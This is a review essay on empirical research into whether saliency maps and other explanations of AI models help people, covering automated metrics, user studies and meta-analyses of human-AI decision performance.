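Deletion and overlap were the only measures whose significant links all ran in the expected direction, each in two of the three groups. With guided backpropagation, for example, a deletion score that was worse by 0.1 went with an error about 4 points larger. Insertion and monotonicity, which are also meant to measure faithfulness, each had one significant link, in the opposite direction to the one expected. People also did better with maps that changed more after a small disturbance. Kares and colleagues suggest that sensitive maps may let users see how the explanation responds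 to small differences between images.

Two of the seven surprises involve sparseness, and they may arise because the paper reads the scale backwards. It takes a low value to mean a concise map, but sparseness and entropy then rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. Software often calculates sparseness so that a higher value means a more concentrated map. If that happened here, the two measures agree, both surprises disappear, and guided backpropagation scores best on five metrics instead of four. The metrics would still not match the human results.

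The remaining surprises may reflect the 12 classes more than the maps. If most people guess that a classifier is right about 80% of the time, they will look accurate on any class where the true figure is near 80%, whatever the map shows. If the maps for those classes happen to be complex, complexity will seem to help. Such coincidences are likely with only 12 classes. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treated dozens of answers about the same class as separate evidence, which makes the links look more certain than they are.

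The metrics also don't match the task. Deletion tests whether a map identifies the pixels behind one prediction, but participants had to judge how often the classifier would be right about a whole class. A faithful map of one photograph contains little information about that.

Using a single model also limits the comparison of methods. Kares and colleagues note that larger benchmarks, with other metrics and more data, ranked Grad-CAM above guided backpropagation, so their study is weak evidence about which method scores best in general. It is better evidence that designers cannot assume people will learn more from a map with better scores. Earlier studies had similar results, including one by Colin and colleagues, which found that faithfulness scores did not predict how useful maps were to people.

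Automated results match human ones more closely when the model and the people do the same task. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues had both people and a neural network classify photographs with all but the most important regions hidden. With regions from Grad-CAM, both did well on indoor scenes and landscapes but badly on objects. With XRAI, the pattern was reversed for both. Their results did not match when the regions came from human eye movements or drawings. Even when the results match, this test shows only that the visible regions are enough to recognise the scene, so it cannot replace a study of what people learn about the model.

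## What experiments with saliency maps find

Automated scores are poor predictors of whether a saliency map helps people, so the main evidence comes from experiments in which people use the maps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* reviews 68 such studies from 52 publications (Müller, 2024 preprint; published in 2025 in the peer-reviewed *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*).

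### Benefits, null effects and costs

Müller searched the literature in February 2024. The review includes only studies in which people used image saliency maps computed for a real neural network and researchers measured their performance, such as accuracy or speed. It leaves out studies that only asked people how much they trusted or liked the maps.

There was no minimum standard of quality for including a study. It could have a tiny sample or no statistical tests, as long as its description made clear what participants had done. Only 53% reported statistical analyses of performance, so requiring these would have excluded almost half of the studies. At least 62% recruited laypeople, and only 9% recruited specialists in the kind of image being judged.

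Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who had maps with people who had none:

| Outcome | Studies reporting it | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55% |
| No effect | 33 | 70% |
| Cost | 14 | 30% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. If maps improved accuracy overall but reduced it for one kind of image, the study counts toward both benefits and harms.

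These counts don't show how much maps help. A gain of 2 percentage points and a gain of 20 each count as one benefit, and a study may find no effect only because it had too few participants to detect one. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages and devotes most of the review to the conditions under which maps helped.

### Judging the model and judging the image

Saliency maps helped more often when people answered questions about the model (AI-focused tasks) than about the image (image-focused tasks). They helped most consistently with detecting bias. With maps, people were more likely to notice that a model relied on something irrelevant and less likely to recommend a biased model.

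Maps rarely helped people classify images. They did not help with everyday objects, which people recognise anyway, or with estimating the exact age of a face, where people presumably knew where to look but not how to turn wrinkles into a number. The few benefits in ordinary classification came from studies that compared maps with random guessing or with randomly chosen image regions. Most studies with medical specialists also found no improvement over having no maps.

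Müller's explanation is that a map helps when knowing where the evidence lies is enough to solve the task, as with the snow behind the wolf. Image-focused tasks can also meet this condition. In two studies, people learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test if they had received maps as feedback. Older research on visual inspection also found that correctly marking a target helps people find it. The review could not check whether saliency maps have the same effect, because the relevant studies compared using an AI that showed maps with using no AI.

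The type of task also affected whether the maps helped with correct or wrong predictions. In AI-focused tasks, they usually helped when the model was wrong, because a strange map is a sign of an error. People also tend to assume that an image they find easy is easy for the AI, and a map can correct that assumption. In image-focused tasks, maps helped only when the model was right. The map for a correct prediction tends to point to useful evidence, while the map for a wrong one can lead people to copy the error.

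This second pattern is plausible but rests on few studies. Müller cites five studies of image-focused tasks, but the review's own classification lists two of them as AI-focused. The boundary between the two types is also unclear. The review classifies deciding whether a picture matches a word as image-focused, but deciding whether to accept an AI's label for a picture as AI-focused, although the two tasks have the same structure.

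### Typical errors, and why the choice of map mattered little

When a map highlights a sensible region, people tend to infer that the AI is correct. In several of the reviewed studies, maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one, they agreed more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. In another study, doctors saw disease in normal images. People can also overlook an important feature because the map doesn't highlight it.

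People also generalize wrongly from maps. They tend to assume that features highlighted in correct predictions are relevant and that those highlighted in wrong predictions are not. Maps also take effort to use. In some studies they slowed people down or overloaded them, and AI developers reported similar problems.

The choice of attribution method had less influence than Müller expected. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of a map, 18 found differences in performance, 9 found none and the other 11 did not compare the versions. But the differences were most prominent when people had to recognise an object from the few fragments a method had left visible, which is not how anyone uses maps in practice. In other tasks, even badly distorted maps usually did little harm. For example, people estimated ages equally well with normal and distorted maps.

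A better saliency map cannot improve performance on a task if people don't need the map to do it. When they do need it, the method used to make the map can matter a great deal. In one bias-detection study, Grad-CAM maps helped people notice that a model relied on an irrelevant feature, while people shown integrated gradients maps did no better than chance.

### Predicting whether a network will see a cat

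*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people predict a model's output. The 64 participants had a technical background. For each of 14 test photographs, they saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would detect a particular animal, which was a cat for half of the photographs and a horse for the other half.

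The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half of the participants saw saliency maps of the examples, and half of each group saw the network's class scores. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph, so the maps could not reveal the answer.

Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The class scores had no significant effect. This 5.6-point benefit is less than one extra correct answer in 14. If that is the true effect, another experiment of the same size would have only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. Without one, the experiment would appear in a review as a null effect.

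Participants mainly struggled to predict errors. Averaged over all groups, they correctly predicted the network's answer for 79.4% of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those in which it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be correct for 67.3% of the photographs, but it was correct for 42.9%. A participant who always answered that the network would report the animal would have been right for 10 of the 14 photographs (71%), although participants could not have known this.

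The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed features that they thought the network responded to. In the groups with maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% in the groups without maps, which more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. Maps could therefore distract people from real causes of errors that have no single location to highlight, such as poor contrast. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest adding information about how much each feature matters across the whole model.

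### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used the same kind of task, predicting a model's output, in three situations with different demands. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 in each situation:

- *Wolves and huskies:* the classifier relied on the background, as in the earlier example with snow, and participants had to discover this.
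- *Leaves:* the classifier separated two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart, and participants had to work out how.
- *Foxes:* the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when it would do so.

Each participant saw one of six kinds of map, no map or a placebo. The placebo map highlighted whatever stands out to the eye in a photograph and had nothing to do with the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images without maps.

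The researchers measured usefulness by dividing accuracy with a given map by accuracy without maps:

utility = P(correct prediction after training with maps) / P(correct prediction after training without maps)

A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The table combines the three rounds, and bold marks a significant improvement over no map:

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
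|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. The placebo did not help, so the improvement must have come from what the maps showed. For leaves, the best maps raised accuracy from about 75% to 85%, but no map helped for foxes.

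The method clearly mattered in the first situation, but no method was best throughout. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for wolves but among the most useful for leaves. Designers therefore cannot assume that the best method in one such experiment will work equally well elsewhere.

Colin and colleagues investigated why maps failed with the foxes. Deletion scores did not explain the failure, and neither did visual complexity, which they estimated from how well a map compressed as a JPEG. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, since a map shows where to look but not which detail matters.

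This explanation fits the limits of saliency maps, but the evidence for it is weaker than the strong correlation makes it seem. The analysis covers many maps but only three pairs of classes, so any other difference between the fox task and the other two could produce the same pattern. Fel similarly concluded in a later thesis that the maps are good enough to find biases in simple cases but ineffective in complex ones.

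### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* is a set of tests for visual explanations in which people judge whether a model's predictions are correct. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used it in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. They tested Grad-CAM and three models designed to be easy to interpret, using photographs of birds and everyday objects. To stop participants from relying on what they already knew, they hid the names of the predicted classes.

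In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would give 25%. The results for Grad-CAM were as follows:

| Measure | Images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the prediction correct | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
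| Judged the prediction correct | Objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Chose the correct class from four | Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Chose the correct class from four | Objects | 51.2% | 30.0% |

On bird images, people accepted the model's wrong predictions almost as often as its right ones. They could often identify the correct class when the model had chosen it, but did little better than guessing when the model was wrong.

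Kim and colleagues attribute the high rate of acceptance to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. Their experiments had no group without explanations, because participants who saw neither class names nor maps would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The experiments therefore cannot show that the maps caused the high rate, since people might accept about two-thirds of predictions whatever they see.

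Participants valued having explanations even though these hardly helped them detect errors. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

The results for the other models are harder to interpret. Two of them, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that in HIVE, people rate vague qualities on too fine a scale and do not see the comparisons as the models make them. This criticism does not apply to the Grad-CAM results.

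### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

The experiment with wolves shows that maps can reveal a bias when the irrelevant feature is easy to see, but an engineer checking a real model may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to rely on an artificial cue, such as a text tag added to images of one class, and called a model faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

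They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Only some knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, TCAV scores or no explanation. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has chosen in advance, such as stripes.

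The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the faulty model. But SmoothGrad significantly lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, in statistical terms, and left the sound model's at 4. The maps made people hesitate, which is useful if it leads to further checks, but not if the model is used anyway. Müller counts the study as evidence of a benefit, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the maps must help to count as effective.

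Maps can also highlight a feature that the model does not use. In a separate analysis without participants, Adebayo and colleagues scored maps by their similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On dog photographs with tags, gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that did not. Areas that are blank in both the gradient map and the ideal map may account for part of this similarity, but an engineer who saw the tag highlighted still could not safely conclude that the model used it. The methods also did poorly at revealing reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

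They advise starting with a suspicion and testing it. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag in X-rays should choose images that contain the tag and compute maps for the class it might be linked to. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. It offers an automated way to compare how well different explanations do this, but the comparison doesn't measure whether people notice the cue.

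Interviews with AI developers in Müller's review are more favourable about debugging at work. The developers said that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model was using. However, some stopped looking once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples. Maps also help with only some faults. In one of the reviewed experiments, they helped participants judge models more realistically when the models relied on an irrelevant cue, but not when the models had wrongly labelled training data or randomly reset weights. With the last two faults, participants tended to ignore the maps and look at the predicted labels.

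### Newer models and newer studies

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks rather than transformers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) examined six transformers, using about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the models had learned from labelled images. The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are foundation models, which are trained on large collections of images and then adapted to many tasks.

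The study tested whether people could understand individual features inside the models. The researchers separated these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many components, each ideally matching one recognisable pattern. Participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, along with heatmaps of the photographs. They then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Other participants described the feature in words.

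On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 for the larger of the two models trained on labels. They scored between 71 and 80 for foundation models of similar size, and agreed less about what those models' features represented. Features were no easier to understand in models that performed better on standard vision tasks, so there is no reason to expect maps to become more helpful just because models improve. But people also scored only 80 for the smaller model trained on labels, about the same as for CLIP and DINOv3, and six models are too few to explain the differences with confidence.

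Participants' confidence was again unreliable. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest score for locating features. Everyone saw heatmaps together with other images, so the experiment cannot show whether the heatmaps helped.

A control experiment in the same work casts doubt on an older way of testing such features, in which people choose which of two images activates a feature more. Colin and colleagues replaced the most informative example images with nearly uninformative ones. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a convolutional network and 53.6% for a transformer, because they could still rule out wrong answers. An earlier study had ranked the convolutional network first, by 83% to 80%, but the transformer ranks first when the scores are measured against these higher baselines.

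Other user studies from 2026 mostly test new kinds of explanation, and their tasks differ from those in the older experiments:

| Study | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) | 200 | Named the object a map pointed to, with or without a correction to the map |
| *MorphoSHAP* (2026) | 43 | Named an object from a heatmap and a partly hidden image, then chose the clearest map |
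| *ConEx* (2026) | 58 | Matched a highlighted concept with examples of it |
| *SketchXplain* (2026) | 10 | Judged skin lesions from maps, drawings or sketches while thinking aloud |

These tasks can show whether an explanation is readable. A participant who correctly says that a map points to the dog has understood the map, but may still be unable to predict when the model will fail. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) is closer to the older experiments. In its study of bird images, participants' predictions counted as correct only if they matched the model's output, even when that output was wrong.

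The recent work therefore doesn't overturn the pattern in Müller's review. However, at least one paper published after the review's search is a counterexample for image-focused tasks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that factory workers and radiologists did better at visual inspection when they saw heatmaps in addition to the AI's score.

Saliency maps don't show what the model detected in the highlighted region. Much of the new research tries to add this information, for example by showing other images that contain the same concept. In the studies that Müller reviewed, adding such information always worked better than a standard map alone. However, many researchers who run these comparisons are promoting a new method and may choose tasks that suit it.

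Concept images also have limits. *When more precision is worse* (2026) points out that they work well when a fault fits into a small patch, such as a piece of background. If a model has learned to recognise people only in one setting, every concept image will show a person in that setting. Users then have to notice that the setting recurs and realise that it shouldn't matter.

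## Whether adding an explanation improves decisions made with AI

The effect of an explanation is the difference between people who see it with the AI's answer and people who see the answer alone. Several meta-analyses have pooled such comparisons. Because the experiments use different tasks and scales, a meta-analysis converts each result to a common unit, usually Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

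M₁ and M₂ are the average results of the two groups, SD is the standard deviation between individuals, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only for small samples. If individuals' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points and a g of 0.1 is about 1 point.

### AI with an explanation and AI alone

The most direct evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which pooled 33 studies from 27 papers. All the studies used tasks with right and wrong answers, and none gave the same person more than one kind of support. Haag left out experiments in which people predicted the model's output instead of making a decision.

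| Comparison | Participants | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation and no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation and AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer. The small benefit that explanations add is uncertain, because the estimate varies with the quality of the studies. Haag assessed each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had dropped participants afterwards. Explanations had a non-significant effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

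Haag's rating was also fairly lenient. A study still counted as low-risk if its only fault was that the researchers had not preregistered it.

An average close to zero could hide large benefits in some studies and large harms in others. About half of the variation between the results was more than chance would produce, which is some sign of this. But when Haag removed the five most unusual results, most of the excess variation disappeared and the average stayed at 0.10. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, but most of the tested explanations still seem to have made little difference.

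The estimate has hardly changed since the first meta-analysis of this question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence...* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine papers and found an effect of 0.07 compared with AI alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Compared with no help, the effect was 0.59. It also estimated that in a new study, the true effect compared with AI alone was likely to lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so a designer could not have used the average to predict whether a particular explanation would help.

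Haag also compared types of explanation. Attributions and other measures of feature importance had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect for attributions differed significantly from zero, but the differences between the types were not significant (p = 0.49), so the results do not show that attributions work better. The estimates for examples and counterfactuals were also much less precise.

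None of these figures covers heatmaps alone. Haag's attribution category includes charts and highlighted words as well as coloured images, and the overall estimates combine all types of explanation. Haag suggests that the match between an explanation and its task matters more than the type. For instance, a counterfactual may suit someone who wants to know what to change but slow down someone who only has to choose a label. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure that match.

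### Compared with the better partner

An organisation can also let the AI decide alone or leave the decision to people. Human-AI synergy means that the pair outperforms whichever partner is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested for synergy using 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

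Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either figure. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it compares experiments that used explanations with separate experiments that did not, and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

What did matter was which partner was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

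| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They interpret this to mean that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to reject advice about it. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, such as chatbots (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. Almost none of the studies were in the 2024 analysis, but the pattern is the same. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on much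 less data, because only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone.

In this update, unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This result calls for caution. The researchers tested many characteristics separately without correcting for the number of tests, and they call this analysis exploratory. Studies with explanations may also have used stronger AI or different tasks. The comparison is with people who had no AI at all, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. *AutoAnalysis* reports no similar link between explanations and synergy.

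Some individuals do beat the AI, which averages don't show. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation and lower among those who read one written to persuade. This analysis was exploratory too, but it suggests that a convincing explanation can discourage people from using what they know.

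### When people learn whether they were right

Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to learn how good the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis to see what participants could have learned. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice, and were not told the correct answer after each one. Only ten of the papers included this feedback.

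Feedback could change how people use an explanation. Someone who sees a heatmap on the edge of a scan may not know whether to worry. After ten such cases with the correct answers, they may have noticed that the AI is usually wrong when the colour is there. Berger and colleagues compared the results for synergy as follows, where a negative value means that the pair did worse than the better partner:

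| Explanations | Results | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The rows differ by about 0.6, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations, so feedback alone does not seem to explain the pattern.

The finding about feedback is the most promising in the meta-analyses, but it rests on 24 results from at most ten papers, and the interval for explanations with feedback still includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the other characteristics from the 2024 analysis one at a time. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but a combination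 of characteristics could still be responsible.

In three studies with data on individual decisions, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI over time, but only when the task gave them useful signals about when to do so. Most papers report one average for the whole session, which would dilute a benefit that appears only towards the end.

At work, feedback is often late or missing. A doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient had the disease, while a doctor who decides against one may never find out. Doctors would therefore learn about the AI's false alarms but not about the cases it missed.

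### How much an explanation could add

An explanation cannot do much to improve decisions that are already close to the best possible. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose that researchers measure the room for improvement before they run an experiment. They use decision theory to score each possible decision by its consequences and calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the available information.

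One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. A biopsy is therefore the best choice whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

Imagine that 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knew only this would order no biopsies and score 0.5. Now imagine that the scans divide patients into two equal groups, with a 70% risk in one and a 10% risk in the other. An ideal doctor would order biopsies only for the high-risk group and score

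(0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6

The information in the scans can raise the score by at most 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. If real doctors already score 0.56 with the scans and the AI's answer, an explanation computed from the same information can add at most 0.04. A gain of 0.03 in an experiment would then be three quarters of the possible improvement, even though it would look small on its own.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation cannot help an ideal decision-maker. Software computes a heatmap from the scan and the prediction, so someone who could extract all the information in those two would learn nothing more from the heatmap. A heatmap can still help real people, but only because they overlook information or do not know how to weigh it. Its value therefore depends on the person using it as well as on the heatmap itself.

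They then reanalysed experiments by other researchers that had tested explanations on text. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The table shows how much more accurate people were with each explanation than without it:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of influential words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
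| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 7 | 3 to 10 |
| Positive or negative, books | Explanation of the AI's preferred label | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Positive or negative, beer | Explanation of the AI's preferred label | −1 | −2 to 0 |

People were poor at spotting fake reviews without an explanation, which left a lot of room for improvement. Most people can tell whether a review is positive, and their decisions already contained nearly all the useful information the explanations could offer. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of benefit before the experiment.

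The result for hotel reviews is harder to interpret because random heatmaps, which served as placebos, produced 7 of the 10 points. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the advantage of real heatmaps between −2 and 8 points, so which words were highlighted may have mattered a little, a lot or not at all. Any highlighting may make people defer to the system. On a task that people do badly, deferring to a better AI raises accuracy even if they don't understand the explanation.

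### Doctors and factory inspectors

Clinical results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. The counts include studies of any kind of explanation, not only heatmaps.

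More direct evidence on heatmaps comes from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution methods often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, showing clinicians similar cases and explanations based on medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions. The food experiments described earlier showed that opinions of a system are a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

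Much of the technology reaches clinics without anyone testing whether explanations improve decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* examined 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in small clinics. Fifteen did not mention explanations, three used them only during development and two showed them to health workers. None of the 20 studies checked whether explanations influenced a decision.

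The clearest results in favour of heatmaps come from visual inspection. In the experiments in the previous section, factory workers and radiologists did better with heatmaps than with the AI's score alone. One likely reason is that inspection is partly a search. If a heatmap highlights a scratch that a worker had missed, the worker can then see it for themselves. A heatmap over a cloudy lung helps a doctor less in choosing between two diseases that look alike, because the doctor had already seen the cloudiness. This fits Müller's review, where maps helped when knowing the location was enough.

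*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven experiments that recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw an AI's advice. In three of them, the doctor and AI together outperformed either one alone. The experiments compared AI support as a whole with no support, so they do not measure the effect of explanations, but they do show where the pairs lost accuracy and therefore what an explanation would need to change.

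In one of the unsuccessful experiments, radiologists classified knee injuries from MRI scans with a simulated AI. In one of the successful ones, specialists diagnosed growths in the bowel from video clips with a real AI tool. The doctors were about equally accurate without help:

| | Knee MRI | Bowel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Doctors after seeing the AI's answer | 77% | 80% |
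| Accepted the AI's correction when they were wrong | 46 of 284 (16%) | 827 of 1,078 (77%) |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 202 of 223 (91%) | 954 of 1,494 (64%) |

If we leave aside the few cases where doctors rejected an answer they and the AI had agreed on, the result follows from a simple formula:

pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases where doctors rightly overruled the AI − share where they wrongly overruled it

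In the MRI experiment, the radiologists overruled the AI correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times, so they performed worse than the AI. With the bowel videos, the AI was overruled correctly 954 times and incorrectly 251 times.

In all four unsuccessful experiments, doctors who were wrong stuck to their answer more often than they accepted the AI's correct one. The radiologists almost never gave in to wrong advice, but they also ignored most of the right advice. Campagner and colleagues call the unsuccessful pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but these counts suggest that the doctors too often resisted correct advice. Every doctor had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

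Research on explanations often focuses on overreliance, and the paper warns that explanations can make people defer too much to the AI. That warning makes sense for the bowel videos, where doctors gave up a correct answer in 36% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The radiologists, however, needed a reason to accept the AI's answer when it was better than theirs. An explanation that simply made people trust the AI more would have helped the radiologists but could have harmed the decisions about the bowel videos. To help in both experiments, an explanation would have to show whether the doctor or the AI was right.

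### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. It also argues that, for this purpose, whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant.

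Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution takes very long but checking one is quick.

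Verification can make even a bad AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time at sorting images into 1,000 categories, and a person who is right 80% of the time. If the explanations always reveal whether the AI is right, the person can accept the correct answers and work out the rest alone:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Together, the person and the AI reach 82% accuracy, slightly more than the 80% the person reaches alone. The AI's low accuracy does no harm because the person never accepts the AI's wrong answers.

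Highlighting helps people verify an AI's answer in some tasks but not in others. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it, the reader only needs to check that sentence. But if an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer might go on to call the film terrible. A heatmap of an X-ray is usually more like the film review, because the highlighted area can be relevant even when the diagnosis is wrong.

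A heatmap can sometimes reveal that the AI has gone wrong, for example by marking something outside the lungs as evidence of lung cancer. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely helps with individual decisions. First, many wrong answers come with a plausible explanation. Second, an implausible explanation does not prove the answer wrong, so the person has to start over and saves no time.

As evidence, they list 29 tests from earlier papers. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Two of the 24 used attribution maps on images, and neither was among those three.

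The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and questions about texts, which differ from the other tasks in more than how easy the answers are to check. A fairer test would keep the task the same and change only that. Fok and Weld propose one in which an AI says which of three maze exits is closest and draws either the path to that exit or the shortest paths to all three. They predict that only the version with three paths will produce synergy, because one path does not show that the others are longer.

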